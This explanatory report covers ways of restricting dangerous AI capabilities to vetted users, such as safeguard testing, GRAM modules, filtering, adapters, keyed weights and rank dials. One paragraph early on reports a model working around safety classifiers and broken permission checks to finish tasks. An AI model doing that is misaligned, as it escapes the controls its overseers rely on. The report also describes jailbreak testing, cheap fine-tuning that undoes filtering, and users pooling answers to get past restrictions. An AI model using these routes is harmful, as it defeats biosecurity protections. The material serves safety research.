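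Outside tests broadly support that assessment. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. Fable 5.1 alone produced no complete exploit. It contributed to a working exploit in four sessions, but Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use queries and got useful information for two, both dual-use.

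These are good results for cybersecurity, but they are much weaker evidence about biology. The biology safeguards have different boundaries, and biology classifiers may not recognise dangerous experiments as well as cybersecurity classifiers recognise attacks on computers. A laboratory or regulator judging a switch for biology capabilities should ask for the same kind of adversarial testing in biology.

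Anthropic does not claim that such testing can rule out failure. Before the June launch, over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one during brief initial testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

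That aim suits defending against attacks that need many attempts. It protects less against someone who needs only a few answers, because the attacker keeps those answers after the developer closes the gap. In biology, a single protocol might solve a problem that had held a project back.

The model itself can also cause failures. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. They still matter because this kind of switch depends on the model staying within the controls around it.

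When a developer relaxes the classifiers for a vetted laboratory, it relies more on the model's own refusal training, which can get weaker from one version to the next. Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful requests in 16 areas without the extra production safeguards. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time, compared with 94.67% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Most of Mythos 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and Anthropic graded the answers strictly. But Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons in longer conversations. A developer that carries a laboratory's exemption over to a new model should therefore repeat these tests with the exemption in place.

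## Switching knowledge in the weights with removable modules

Another option is to switch the knowledge itself instead of the safeguards. GRAM, a method Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, would do this by keeping each restricted domain in a removable part of the weights. It builds on several earlier attempts to separate different kinds of knowledge inside a neural network.

### From separate experts to masked updates

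A transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention combines information from different places in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the result separately for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary training, every piece of text updates the weights in both parts, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network.

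Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced the MLP in every layer with eight MLPs, called experts, one for each domain of text. Of the eight experts, medical papers updated only the medical one. To test whether removing an expert also removed its knowledge, the researchers switched off the medical expert and measured perplexity on medical papers. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 12.4 to 18.6, about two-thirds of the way to the 21.9 of a model trained without medical papers. Text from all eight domains still trained the same attention weights, however, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's domain.

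Gradient routing gives finer control. Training uses the gradient to determine how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) apply a mask to the gradient, and the mask varies with the text. For text on a restricted topic, the mask can block adjustments everywhere except in a chosen region of the network. The whole network still helps to predict the text, but only that region learns from it, so deleting the region should remove most of what the model learned from the text.

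They tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the region also damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text, so they repaired it with brief fine-tuning. Even after a little retraining on hazardous biology texts, the model's loss (the standard measure of prediction error) was 0.182 higher than before on such texts, and only 0.032 higher on ordinary ones. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the region had learned more virology than they had explicitly routed to it.

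In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a less damaging way to do this. Their method, selective gradient masking, also trains the model on some general text with the removable region switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. With these deleted, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model trained without those articles, probably because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, which a filter for biology articles leaves in. The method reduced training efficiency on general topics by 5–6%.

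Shilov and colleagues pointed out that one such training run produces both a complete model for trusted users and a model with the region deleted for everyone else. Two models are not enough for a biosecurity laboratory, whose profile includes virology but excludes cybersecurity. GRAM addresses this by giving each domain its own removable module.

### What GRAM adds to each layer

GRAM keeps an ordinary MLP in each layer, called the core, and adds a much smaller MLP beside it for each restricted domain. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues tested, the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four small MLPs had 640. A module is the set of small MLPs for one domain across all 24 layers, and it has about 49 million weights.

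The output of the layer's MLP part is the sum of the outputs of whichever MLPs are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

In this formula, $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers that represents an incoming token, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the small MLPs. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so $m_1$ is 1.

Suppose each configuration lists the core first, then the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code modules, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The public's configuration is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which uses only the core's output. The diagnostic laboratory's is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which adds the virology module's output to the core's at every layer. The developer can switch between the two without further training. Unlike many large models, GRAM has no router, a component that learns which experts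 to use for each token. The developer sets the switches for each user, and the wording of a request cannot turn a module on.

### One general batch and one virology batch

In GRAM, an MLP called "virology" comes to hold virology knowledge only because of rules about which parts of the model learn from which text. The developer trains the model on batches of text, and each batch's label determines which parts are switched on and which parts training may change.

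When a training batch contains general text, such as web pages about the history of railways, the core is on and the modules are usually off. The model predicts each token, and the training procedure adjusts the core to reduce the errors. In some of these batches, the procedure also switches on one module at random, which takes part in the prediction and learns from the text too. The probability of this is called core robustness, and it was 0.2 in the 800-million-parameter model. These batches matter because the laboratory will also write emails and analyse spreadsheets with the virology module attached, and the core has to work equally well with and without it.

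When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module are on, and the other three modules are off. Because the core contributes to the prediction, the virology module does not have to learn English or basic chemistry. The training procedure always updates the virology module. It updates the core with a probability called auxiliary spread, which was 0.5 in the same model. In the remaining virology batches, the core still contributes to the prediction, but its weights do not change. The same rule applies to the attention weights and everything else that all configurations share.

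With the auxiliary spread set to 0.5, about half of the virology batches changed general weights that stay in the public's copy, so deleting the module cannot remove every trace of those papers. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text, which would require a spread of 0.

### Measuring what is left: the compute ratio

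A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so the same small difference in loss can represent very different amounts of training. This makes loss hard to compare across domains and model sizes.

Roland and colleagues therefore converted loss into a compute ratio. They trained a reference model of the same size on all the text and recorded its loss in each domain about 100 times during training. The compute ratio for a domain is the fraction of its training that the reference model needed to match the tested model's loss in that domain.

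Suppose the reference model trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.70 at step 10,000 and 2.50 at the end. A GRAM model with its virology module deleted has a loss of 2.70. The reference model reached that loss at step 10,000, so the compute ratio is 10,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.5. If switching the module on lowers the loss to 2.50, the ratio rises to 1. The ratio can go above 1 if the tested model's loss falls below 2.50.

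To read off values between the recorded points, and beyond the last one, they fitted a smooth curve to the reference model's loss in each domain:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

$s$ is the number of training steps, and the other three quantities are constants fitted to the data. For a given loss, the curve gives the number of steps the reference model would have needed to reach it. The ratio is the tested model's number divided by the reference model's.

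The ratio is useful when compared with that of a filtered model, which was never trained on the restricted text. A removed domain should still score above 0, because a model trained on English and general science can predict much of a virology paper without having been trained on one. A ratio of 0.5 also does not mean that half the knowledge is gone, since the two losses in the example differ by only 8%.

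### Children's stories

The first experiment used about 2 million short children's stories, written by a language model and each labelled with one of 48 topics. In a 26-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order, which included "Alien Encounters" and "A Deadline or Time Limit", and pooled the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the general stories alone and one for each of the four topics, on the general stories plus that topic.

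They also tested adapters, which are small sets of weights that a developer trains after the main model and can attach or leave off. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five configurations. A good result is high in the first two columns and low in the third.

| Method | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
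| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix experts | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A score of 0.77 for a deleted topic is consistent with effective removal, because the filtered models, which had never read a story on that topic, scored 0.78. Stories about other topics teach a model most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens. Each method was trained three times, and the differences between GRAM and filtering are within the variation between runs. DEMix did badly because its experts do not share a core MLP, so each had to learn basic language from its own small portion of the stories.

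In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in his yard. With the module deleted, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. The story still made sense, but the model had replaced the aliens with something it had learned from other topics.

On the same stories, with the auxiliary spread probability at 0, so that restricted topics never changed the core, deleted topics scored 0.69, but topics switched on reached only 0.88. Setting it to 1 raised the scores to 0.89 for deleted topics and 1.04 for those switched on, and general performance rose from 0.90 to 0.97. A developer therefore has to choose between a cleaner deletion and a better model, and a cautious setting gives both the laboratory and the public a worse model.

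Core robustness mainly determines whether vetted users or everyone else get the better general model. With core robustness set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module removed but 0.87 with one attached, so a vetted user given access would have had a model that performed worse on everything else. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core had come to depend on having a module attached, and the score without one fell to 0.79. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both settings.

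They also raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, keeping the total amount of text on those topics the same. General performance stayed around 0.88, and performance on the switched-on topics stayed at about 0.9. Scores on the deleted topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising modestly as each module got less text to learn from. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants finer control than switching all of virology on or off. But comparing virus sequences and growing the virus have much more in common than a story about aliens and a story about a deadline, so they may be harder to separate.

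### Four real domains

In the second experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens (0.25% of the total) for each of four restricted domains. The virology text came from papers in Europe PMC, a repository of life-science literature. The restricted code was in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private software. They included general scientific papers in the core text so that a module could not score well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

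GRAM again performed close to the filtered models on general text and on the domains switched off. Roland and colleagues report that it did better than filtering on the domains switched on. They think it did better because a GRAM model trains on all four restricted domains, and some of what it learns from one helps with another. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with that module on. Deleting modules also withstood a small amount of malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. GRAM produced all five configurations from one training run, compared with five runs for filtering. The researchers shortened GRAM's run slightly to make up for its extra weights.

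A few sample sentences show which words became harder to predict after a deletion. In one sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed on the grammatical words around them. These sentences were chosen as illustrations, so the average over the whole domain is still the stronger evidence.

The virology module held what the virology papers added to the rest of the training text. More than four-fifths of that text was educational web pages, which presumably included ordinary explanations of viruses and vaccines that would have stayed in the core. This is mostly an advantage for the public configuration, but it also means that GRAM, like a filter, depends on the developer finding the sensitive material.

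A module can be partly on. Roland and colleagues replaced the 0 or 1 in the formula with values in between, and performance in the module's domain rose steadily with the value while general performance stayed flat. A developer could use this to give a laboratory partial access, but only by making the model worse at all of virology. The developer could not use it to let a hospital compare virus sequences without also giving the hospital some of the knowledge about growing viruses.

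### Combining modules, and the comparison with adapters

Adapters are GRAM's closest competitor. The developer trains the main model on general text only, freezes its weights, and then trains a separate adapter for each domain. The public gets the main model alone, which was not trained on the restricted text, and the laboratory gets it with the virology adapter attached. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM. The model scored about 0.95 on virology with the adapter attached.

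Roland and colleagues caution that the experiment suited adapters, because each was trained only briefly on a small amount of text. An adapter may lack the capacity for a much larger body of knowledge. In a separate test at 100 million parameters, they gave GRAM's modules the structure of adapters and built the adapters as small MLPs, and neither change made much difference. The two methods differ mainly in when and how the added weights learn, rather than in the shape of those weights.

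The methods differed more clearly when several domains were switched on at once. With all four GRAM modules active, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, whereas attaching all four adapters worsened performance in every category. GRAM's result is surprising because its training never included a batch with all the modules on, and Roland and colleagues cannot yet clearly explain why it works.

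Four modules that can each be on or off allow 16 configurations, all from a single training run, according to Anthropic's summary. The published results cover six of them: the core alone, the core with each of the four modules, and the core with all four. No results are reported for the six possible pairs or the four possible sets of three. Since the configuration with all four modules worked, these probably would too, but a vaccine company that wanted virology together with a module for its own software would be using a combination that the experiments did not measure.

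This gap does not affect the diagnostic laboratory, because its configuration was tested. Combining modules matters more for a developer with dozens of narrow categories, because a typical customer would need several at once.

### When half the labels are missing

All the results so far assume that every batch has a correct label. A real training set contains an enormous amount of text that nobody has read, and an automated labeller will miss some of the virology in its patents, lecture notes or forum posts. With data filtering, the model learns whatever the filter misses.

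Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by removing them from half the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general text. For that text, GRAM switched on the core and all four modules and let all of them learn. With every module deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two methods.

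This is the strongest result in GRAM's favour. It seems surprising at first because the extra rule lets unlabelled virology papers update the core. The proposed explanation is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the virology module has learned about viral proteins from labelled papers, it also helps to predict unlabelled papers on the same subject. The core then has fewer errors to correct, so it learns less from those papers, and the module continues to specialise.

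Shilov and colleagues had measured something similar with their own method. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. With a filter, the leak is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. The share that leaked also fell as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

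The 0.60 may not hold for real labelling errors. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, whereas a real labeller would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as virology written in an unusual style. If the module had never learned from labelled text of that kind, it might absorb much less of it. They list such errors as a question for further research. They also changed the sizes of the core and the modules for this test, and reported only the configuration with every module deleted. The result is therefore informative about what the public would lose when labels are missing, but not about how well the laboratory's configuration would work.

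### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The general text grew with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the restricted text stayed at 1% of that amount. They compared GRAM, adapters and filtering with virology on and the other three domains off.

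All three methods kept general performance close to the reference model's, and scores in the switched-off domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any domain mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement in nuclear physics has to come from text about nuclear physics, and a model without that text falls further behind.

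The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The researchers did three training runs per method for models of up to 800 million parameters, but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so it is unclear how much those results would vary. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was also well above the trend, which the researchers traced to a change in their training procedure.

Developers with limited hardware can train with large batches by processing several small ones, adding up their adjustments and applying the total in one step. The way Roland and colleagues added up the adjustments in the smaller GRAM models seems to have diluted what the modules learned from their own domains. To compensate, they showed the models restricted text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they fixed the procedure but kept the extra restricted text, which left the model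 better at virology than they had intended.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without the extra text, fixing the procedure raised the score for domains switched on from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score for domains switched off barely moved, from 0.70 to 0.69. So the removal result at 5 billion parameters is probably sound, but the retention result is not a fair test of whether GRAM matches filtering at that size. Anthropic's statement that GRAM matched filtering at every size needs this qualification. A dotted line on the published graph marks the researchers' guess at the correct retention value.

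A more basic caution is that the compute ratio compares each model with a reference model of the same size, and the reference models get better as they grow. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the domains they are supposed to lack. The absolute level is what matters to a developer deciding what to release to the public, because a very large model could fall far behind its reference in virology and still know enough to help someone dangerous.

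### From predicting text to answering a scientist

The models in these experiments only continue a piece of text. Before the diagnostic laboratory could ask one why a test had missed a strain, the developer would have to fine-tune it to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the fine-tuning data includes good answers to virology questions, and the core learns from them, some of the knowledge would move back into the part of the model that everyone gets. To prevent this, the developer might have to label the fine-tuning data by domain as well and route it to the modules in the same way, but Roland and colleagues did not test this.

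Loss is also only an indirect measure of what laboratories and regulators want to know. It usually predicts how well a model will do on practical tasks, as Roland and colleagues point out, but it is an average over many tokens. A model could predict virology papers noticeably worse and still reproduce the one protocol that an attacker needs. It could also score well with the module on and be of little use in repairing a diagnostic test. Shilov and colleagues considered their own models too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous capability, so the earlier work does not fill this gap.

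No developer is known to use GRAM in a commercial model, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering effort and added complexity may deter the largest companies. GRAM's categories are also hard to change after training. A developer can redraw a classifier's boundary in weeks, but moving a topic from a GRAM module into the core would require relabeling the training text and probably retraining at least part of the model.

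## Choosing among other switches inside the model

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to imitate a family of separately filtered models, so a developer with enough money could train the family instead. Researchers have proposed several cheaper switches that work inside the model. They differ mainly in how much extra training they need, how selectively they restrict the model, and whether they still work after someone copies the weights.

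### A family of filtered models

The main drawback of a filtered family is that each profile needs its own full training run. In branching, the developer instead trains one base model on general text, makes several copies and fine-tunes each on one restricted domain. Roland and colleagues found that branching performed about as well as filtering and took no more training than a single ordinary model. But the developer must still store and run a complete model for every profile, and the biosecurity copy would occupy expensive hardware even when few laboratories were using it.

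The developer also has to decide how much text to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. That favours filtering out all of advanced virology over filtering out only methods of growing viruses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that models can learn a capability from short passages inside longer documents. Deleting every document that contains such a passage would also remove a great deal of harmless text, so the paper studies deleting individual tokens instead. Its experiments try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

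Filtering gives weaker protection than it first appears to if an attacker has the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

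Most of that damage was to predictions for a single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Predictions for the influenza family barely changed. A filter can therefore look effective on average while having almost no effect on predictions for a particular dangerous virus.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost ability and used at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing an earlier filter on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. Undoing that filter takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing refusal training or unlearning, but the expense would not stop a funded group.

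Someone who can only send requests to the developer's servers cannot retrain the model in this way. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a filtered model may regain a missing capability through tools such as online retrieval. If the public model can search the web, the developer has to restrict what the model can find as well as what it learns in training.

A filtered family suits a developer that needs only two or three profiles and can keep the weights private. It also gives a company that publishes its weights more protection than refusal training would, though not enough to rely on alone.

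### Adapters on a filtered base

Adapters, the closest alternative to GRAM, usually use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the base model's large grids of weights unchanged and adds a correction to each, built from two thinner grids with far fewer numbers. Attaching the virology adapter applies its corrections, and removing it restores the base model exactly.

The base model has to be trained on filtered data, because if it had already learned virology, leaving the adapter off would not remove that knowledge. In the GRAM experiments, the base and all its adapters together took no more training than one ordinary model. The researchers mixed general text into each adapter's training so that the adapter would not damage the model's other abilities.

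The main advantage of adapters over GRAM is that a developer can add a domain after the base model is finished. If a vaccine company asked for a configuration that covered the company's own software, the developer could train an adapter for it without changing anyone else's model. In the comparison with GRAM, however, adapters interfered with one another when combined, and incomplete labels let restricted knowledge into the base model.

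Adapters also make a model harder to serve efficiently. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, note that servers are most efficient when many requests share the same weights. Requests that need different adapters are harder to process together. Storage is a smaller problem, since an adapter 1% the size of a 100-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.9 gigabytes.

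Each request also needs the right adapter. The simplest way to choose it is for the service to look up the account's permissions. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) moves the decision into the model, where a special token represents the user's access key and a small network uses it to select an adapter. This allows a different decision for every request, but a trained network can make mistakes that a permissions lookup cannot. The method also selects only one adapter at a time, so a company that needed help with both virology and its own software would need an adapter trained on both.

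### Passwords in the prompt

An earlier idea was to train the model to reveal a capability only when the user's prompt contains a secret password. Greenblatt and colleagues built such password-locked models in 2024 to test methods of drawing out hidden capabilities. El Feghali and colleagues describe a locked model as imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. Also in 2024, Tang and colleagues trained models to refuse every instruction that came without the right key.

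SudoLM (Liu et al., 2025) is closer to what a biosecurity laboratory needs. It trains the model to answer questions in a restricted field only when the prompt includes the credential, without changing the model's public behaviour.

These methods take little compute because they need only fine-tuning, but the restricted knowledge stays in the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model to use that knowledge only when given the password, and further training can undo this restriction. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered locked capabilities with a small number of example answers. Password-locking is therefore useful for building test models with a known hidden ability, but it is a poor way to restrict access to virology knowledge.

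### One set of weights, rearranged by a key

El Feghali and colleagues also use a secret key, but in their tiered language models the key is a list of weights to swap rather than part of the prompt. Anyone can download the weights and run them as they are, in the public configuration. A user with the key first swaps certain attention heads and MLP neurons between layers, which rearranges the same weights into a more capable model.

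Swapping parts of an ordinary model ruins it, so the developer has to plan for the key from the start. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from general text in both arrangements. The swappable weights, about 5% of the total, learn only when they are in the keyed arrangement. The rest learn in both, so the public configuration comes to rely mostly on the weights that never move.
2. The developer freezes the other 95% and trains the swappable weights on the restricted text in the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change that would alter the public configuration's predictions.

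Running both arrangements at every step of the first stage would roughly double the compute required. In a 180-million-parameter model, training the keyed arrangement on only every twentieth step worked nearly as well and added about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

Models of this size are too small to test on real virology, so El Feghali and colleagues used stand-ins. In a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed configuration learned Spanish and the public one did not. In the smaller model, the keyed configuration recalled all 400 invented biographical records and the public one recalled none.

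They then attacked the smaller model as someone with the weights but not the key might. Fine-tuning the public configuration on half the records revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Applying part of the correct key recovered almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of the key.

These results are encouraging for so small a change to the model, but the records contain arbitrary facts, such as a fictional person's exact salary. Virology is different because an attacker can train on published papers and learn general principles that apply to the withheld papers. A simple detector also partly identified which weights the key moves, though not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues do not claim a cryptographic proof, and a determined attacker could try methods they did not test.

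The design would suit a hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers and so cannot use a developer's hosted service. The key for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. That also makes it easy to leak, and a leaked key would unlock every copy of the weights, including downloaded copies that the developer could not change.

The method's tiers also suit a biosecurity laboratory poorly. El Feghali and colleagues trained a version with three keys, in which each tier includes everything below it. If a virology laboratory and a cybersecurity company were on different tiers, whichever had the higher one would also get the other's restricted knowledge. Independent keys might solve this, but the experiment did not include them.

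### Turning down the rank

All of these methods except password locking require the developer to plan the separation before training the main model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up the weights is impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from shared abilities without damaging the model. It proposes changing the model's activations during each request, with no further training. GRAM's results suggest that separating the weights is more practical than the paper claims, at least for small models whose developers label the text beforehand. But a method that works on a finished model would be far easier to adopt.

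Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, found a way to put a dial on an existing model. Much of a network's calculation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights called matrices. They replace a matrix with a sum of simple components in a fixed order, and the dial determines how many of them the model may use:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$$

$W(g)$ is the matrix at setting $g$, and each product $B_i A_i$ is one component. The number of independent components is the matrix's rank. The model uses every component at the highest setting. At lower settings it doesn't use those at the end of the list, so it can't perform some calculations. The operator can raise the setting again at any time because the components are still stored.

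Simply cutting components from a finished model damages it badly. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model at both the full setting and a randomly chosen lower setting in every step, so it learns to work at both. This took about a billion tokens of general text for one model with half a billion parameters.

A single setting for the whole model can only make it weaker overall. On a test of whether the brackets in a string match, a one-billion-parameter model with a lower rank still solved easy cases but failed more of the hard ones. Rauba and colleagues use this to limit the capability each request gets, starting at a low setting and raising it only if the model seems uncertain. That would be risky for virology, because an attacker's difficult request would also get a higher setting unless the service checked who was asking.

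Restricting some capabilities but not others requires separate dials in different layers. In the half-billion-parameter model, most individual dials had little effect on exam scores, but a few affected particular subjects much more than others. Rauba and colleagues found combinations that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, without lowering performance on their other measures. They caution that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover the capabilities a dial suppresses. Someone who stole the weights could also turn every dial to full.

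### What happens when restrictions combine

Patrikas Vanagas, who worked on the rank dial, then examined with Mačijauskas and Lopata how one model could serve many users with different restrictions. In *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), they put a dial on each of the three MLP matrices in all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. With ten settings on each of the 84 dials, the model has $10^{84}$ possible configurations. The biology restriction they eventually selected turned down only four dials.

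These configurations form a mathematical structure called a lattice. One configuration is below another if none of its dials is set higher. Any two configurations have a meet, which is the highest configuration below both, and a join, which is the lowest configuration above both. For each dial, the meet takes the lower of the two settings and the join takes the higher.

Suppose the model has only two dials, one mainly affecting virology and the other mainly affecting cybersecurity. The diagnostic laboratory may use virology but not cybersecurity, so its settings are (10, 4). A security company has the opposite settings, (4, 10). If the company asked for a public help desk that needed neither field, the developer would apply both restrictions and get the meet, (4, 4).

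If the laboratory and the company share answers, each can pass along the questions it can't get answered itself, so together they have access to both fields. The join of their profiles is (10, 10), the full model. Neither has bypassed a safeguard, and each profile is right for its own user. Pooling answers would defeat GRAM's modules or a set of adapters in the same way. A developer that worries about users working together has to test the join as well as each user's own configuration.

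When one user is subject to two restrictions, the restrictions should add up. Their meet does this by removing every calculation that either one removes. If turning down a dial never improved the model's answers, the help desk could be no better at virology than the company, and no better at cybersecurity than the laboratory. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, however, turning down a single dial raised a score, by up to 4.3 percentage points. On questions reserved for the final test, no combined restriction restored more than 2.4 points, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

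Usefulness is less predictable, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the model scores the correct answer to an ordinary medical question 10 points above the best wrong answer, and each restriction reduces that margin by 6. The laboratory's and the company's configurations each have one restriction, so they still answer correctly, with a margin of 4. The help desk's configuration has both, so its margin is −2 and its answer is wrong.

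If every ordinary question were like this one, tests of either restriction alone would find no damage, but the two together would make the model fail every question. Vanagas and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no formula can set an upper limit on the combined damage using only the damage from each restriction alone. A developer therefore has to test every combination it intends to offer.

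### The tests on Qwen3-1.7B

The researchers searched for restrictions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge. They also tracked performance on ordinary exam subjects, some related to the restricted fields and some unrelated, such as philosophy and US history. To protect the model's fluency, they allowed its perplexity on general text to rise by no more than 10%.

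A search through thousands of configurations will find some that did well by luck. Vanagas and colleagues therefore split the questions in half before they began, searched with one half, and looked at the other only once, at the end. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on that second half. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Restriction | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cybersecurity | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Rise in perplexity |
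|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12% |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37% |

The effects of the restrictions roughly add up. The biology and chemistry restrictions each lowered the hazardous biology score by about 4 points, and together they lowered it by 6.8. But these effects are far too small to protect anyone. With the biology restriction on, the model still answered about 61% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 65% at full capability and 25% for guessing. The same restriction's measured effect was twice as large on the questions used in the search.

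The restrictions were also unselective. Each of the three lowered the biology score by almost the same amount. A diagnostic laboratory with only the cybersecurity restriction on would therefore have lost almost as much biology capability as a user whose access to biology the developer meant to restrict, and it would have kept all its cybersecurity capability.

No cybersecurity restriction that the search accepted stayed within the fluency budget. The one in the table came closest, at 12%, but it did not lower the cybersecurity score on the second half of the questions. This is partly because the model knew less about cybersecurity to begin with, and a restriction cannot lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong. When the researchers compared only questions the full model could answer, cybersecurity responded to single dials about as much as biology did, and chemistry was unusually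 easy to suppress. They conclude that these dials give little control over cybersecurity knowledge. This does not show that the knowledge is inseparable, since some of it may lie elsewhere, such as in the attention weights, which have no dials.

Combining restrictions also made the model less fluent. When the researchers combined restrictions that they had selected separately, none of the combinations from 24 runs stayed within the 10% limit. A single search for a joint restriction did find some that stayed within the limit, so a developer would probably do better to search for each combination directly. The model answered 92 related exam questions correctly under the biology and chemistry restrictions when each was on alone, but it got three of them wrong when both were on.

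A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost much more of its usefulness. No single restriction changed its accuracy on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17 points. This is the failure in the two-user example, and a developer who tested each restriction only on its own would have missed it.

The procedure took about 45 hours of computing on single graphics processors, so other groups can easily repeat it on larger models or with dials in other places. Probe tests suggested that the selected restrictions removed some knowledge instead of just hiding answers, but there was little removal to examine. For now, the lattice is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than the dials are for switching capabilities on and off.

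### Comparing the switches

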